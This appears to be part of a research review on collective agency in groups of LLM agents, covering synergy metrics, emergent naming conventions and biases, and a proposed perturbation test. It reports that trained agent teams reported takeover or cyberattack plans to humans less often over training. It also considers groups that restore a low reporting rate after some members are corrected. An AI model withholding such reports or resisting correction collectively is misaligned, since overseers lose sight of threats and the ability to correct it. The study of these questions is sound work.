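For example, suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, except that if they match in one round they always match in the next, and if they differ they keep differing. From both guesses together, we can predict whether the agents will match in the next round, which is one bit of information. We can predict nothing from either guess alone, so *S* is 1 − 0 = 1. If the agents instead start with the same random guess and repeat it every round, each guess alone gives one bit of information about the next round, and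 *S* is 1 − 2 = −1. A well-coordinated group can therefore have a negative score because its members' information overlaps.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. About 3.5% of groups individually passed the practical criterion at the 5% significance level, fewer than the roughly 5% that would pass by chance if there were no synergy. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling the groups, whose corrected scores tended to be above zero with every prompt. On a second measure, based on pairs of agents, synergy was significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the third prompt.

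Only the third prompt made the groups settle into a stable, predictable pattern. This stability came from pairwise alignment, since three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error no better than the best pair's did. Riedl suggests that the agents were all adjusting to the same public feedback instead of forming a more complex arrangement. Synergy predicted success only in combination with overlapping information. The third prompt's estimated benefit to groups through increased synergy just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

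Success rates varied widely among other models. Depending on the prompt, groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B solved 5.5 to 14% of games, while groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 60 to 75%. Agents using Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in circles about what the others were doing and never settled on a guess. All these models are now old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current teams.

Synergy shows that the whole contains information missing from the separate parts, but it doesn't show that the group corrects itself toward a goal. Riedl notes that similar structure arises in systems as simple as the spread of a contagion. The groups did have a goal in this game, but it came from the prompts, which told every agent to help the group reach the hidden number.

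### Preferences that appear only in a group

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied whether a population of agents would agree on one name when nobody had assigned them that outcome. They repeatedly drew two agents from a population of 24 and asked each to pick a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five rounds and did not know that they belonged to a population. With ten names to choose from, populations of three of the four models tested had agreed on one name by round 15.

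The researchers then offered only two names, Q and M. Agents with no memory chose each about half the time, but their populations favoured M, a bias that appeared by the third interaction. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. The members therefore did have a bias, but only in how they reacted to certain experiences, so testing a fresh agent on its own would not reveal it.

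In another experiment, every agent in the population started out using the weaker name. Llama 3.1 populations switched to the stronger one on their own, even though all the agents were already winning full points and their own goals gave them no reason to change. This is the closest result so far to an AI group restoring an outcome that nobody assigned. It also meets the stricter test, in which a group is disturbed while its members' goals stay satisfied. Divided ant colonies met this test too.

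Still, a simpler process can explain it. Agents occasionally try the other name, and more often when the weaker name is in use, so the population drifts toward the stronger one. Nobody has blocked the population's usual route to the stronger name to see whether it finds another. Conventions also varied greatly in strength. To overturn one, researchers added agents that always used the other name, and the share of the population they needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name.

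In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated much larger populations using the models' recorded probabilities of choosing each word. Interaction could strengthen or reverse individual preferences, or create new ones. For example, single Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, a population that reached agreement always chose the same word.

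*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that a convention with only one possible outcome is "social scaffolding" and not a norm. That may be right about norms, but a fixed outcome isn't evidence against a goal, since a thermostat returns to the same temperature every time. In other settings, agents don't always agree on one convention. When *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) placed agents in networks, most runs narrowed to three or fewer conventions within about 200 rounds, but only a minority reached a single one.

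### A team trained on one reward

These populations played simple games, whereas *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained whole organisations to do long tasks. A chief executive agent could hire up to eight specialists. All the agents used the same weights, and training reinforced all their actions according to one collective reward. In software-building tasks, the share of hires with a leading role rose from about 1% to 11%. The share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Nobody asked for these changes, but they could help a team earn more reward.

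Another change is harder to explain that way. In test scenarios, the agents kept refusing to take part in a takeover or a cyberattack, but they reported such plans to humans less often as training went on. In a third scenario, involving a doctored safety report, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though their experiments did not isolate the cause. Losing a habit for lack of reward differs from having a goal of keeping humans uninformed, because only a team with that goal would resist attempts to restore reporting.

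Larger groups may be too loosely connected to have goals of their own. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) studied groups of 8 to 512 agents and found that delegation increased with group size, but merging results did not keep up. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 25 agents each controlled part of a shared canvas and were told to do something together. Each agent made a coherent picture, but the pictures formed an incoherent collage.

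### A perturbation test for AI groups

A perturbation test could distinguish a fading habit from a group goal. The experimenter would first watch some groups for an outcome they settle on that no prompt, reward or program assigns. She would write it down, then disturb that outcome in new groups in several ways and see whether they restore it.

| Disturbance | What a group goal predicts | What the experimenter must rule out |
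|---|---|---|
| Replace some members | The newcomers come to support the outcome | The newcomers would produce it without the group |
| Block a channel | The group restores the outcome by another route | The outcome never depended on communication |
| Change some members' instructions | The other members compensate | The outcome barely moves because most members are unchanged |

Suppose each incident reaches one of nine agents, and each agent reports 20% of the incidents it sees. The experimenter tells three of them to report everything. If nothing else changes, the group will report about 47% of incidents. If the other six start steering incidents away from those three and reporting falls back toward 20%, the group is restoring the low rate. If reporting stays at 47%, the agents probably just had a weak habit of reporting.

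The results of replacing members are harder to interpret when all of them are copies of one model, because a newcomer brings the same tendencies as the agent it replaces. Newcomers based on a different model that lacks those tendencies would make a better test. The experimenter should replace the coordinator separately, in case the goal belongs to it alone. As a control, she could show each agent recorded messages from an earlier run, so that the members could not influence one another. If the outcome recovered just as well, the group's interactions would not explain the recovery.

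Existing experiments cover parts of this test. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) disrupted software teams by randomly shutting down agents. The success rate of MetaGPT, a well-known design, fell from 70.5% to 7.4%, while the researchers' own design, which detects and replaces failing agents, fell from 75.3% to 71.1%. Their design's success rate was 65.3% when they scrambled agents' prompts and 67.9% when they corrupted messages. This is impressive error correction, but the researchers built in the means of recovery and assigned the goal.

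*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) comes closer to blocking a channel. It describes groups that shared a limited supply of apples and suffered sudden losses. Groups of language models coped much worse with severe losses when they could not communicate. Human groups were more resilient than the models in every condition. The models' recovery doesn't show that the group had a separate goal, because keeping the apples and trees healthy is also in each player's long-term interest.

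*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) applies similar reasoning to social norms. It argues that matching behaviour does not prove that a group has a norm, and proposes removing possible mechanisms to see which ones the behaviour depends on. Nobody appears to have run the full test on an outcome that no one assigned.

### Three cases

The three main views of agency give different answers about the kinds of AI group that already exist or soon could.

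| Case | Scale-free view | Self-maintenance | Unity of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coordinated coding team | An agent to some degree, if the team as a whole corrects errors | Not an agent | Largely meets the condition |
| An open market of agents | May have a goal, such as balancing supply and demand | Not an agent | Fails, because the traders' aims conflict |
| Many unconnected copies of one model | Many possible agents, but no collective one | Not an agent | Fails, because the copies have no joint task |

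The coding team is the strongest candidate. On the scale-free view, it matters whether the team still restores a working program when its coordinator fails, but not that a person chose the goal. A team that replaces lost members is a little like a body that replaces cells, but people still supply the team's hardware. The team would come closer to self-maintenance if its work paid for its computing and repairs.

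Okasha's unity condition requires an evolutionary history. Training a team of models on a collective reward is a rough equivalent, because it keeps changes that raise the whole team's score. A team that a user assembles from ready-made models has no such history, so it can meet only the looser version of the condition, which requires that its parts now work toward the same end.

The views differ most clearly on markets. In a textbook competitive market, trade settles at the quantity that gives buyers and sellers the largest combined gain. A model of the market as one agent seeking that gain could therefore predict how the quantity responds when costs change, although no trader is trying to maximise the combined gain. Here the causal test would support the scale-free view. But Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that capable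 agents can each act rationally for their own users yet produce a poor result for everyone, for example by using up a shared resource. The one-agent model would then predict badly.

Unconnected copies are an aggregate on all three views, although the causal test could count them as one agent for the same reason it counts the two puzzle solvers as one. The perturbation test gives a clearer answer, because the copies would not make up for any that an engineer shut down. The copies could still have a large combined effect. If each slightly favoured the same supplier, that supplier might gain as much as it would from a conspiracy. Retraining the model would remove the bias from every copy, whereas a group with a goal of its own might restore the outcome after engineers had corrected some of its members.
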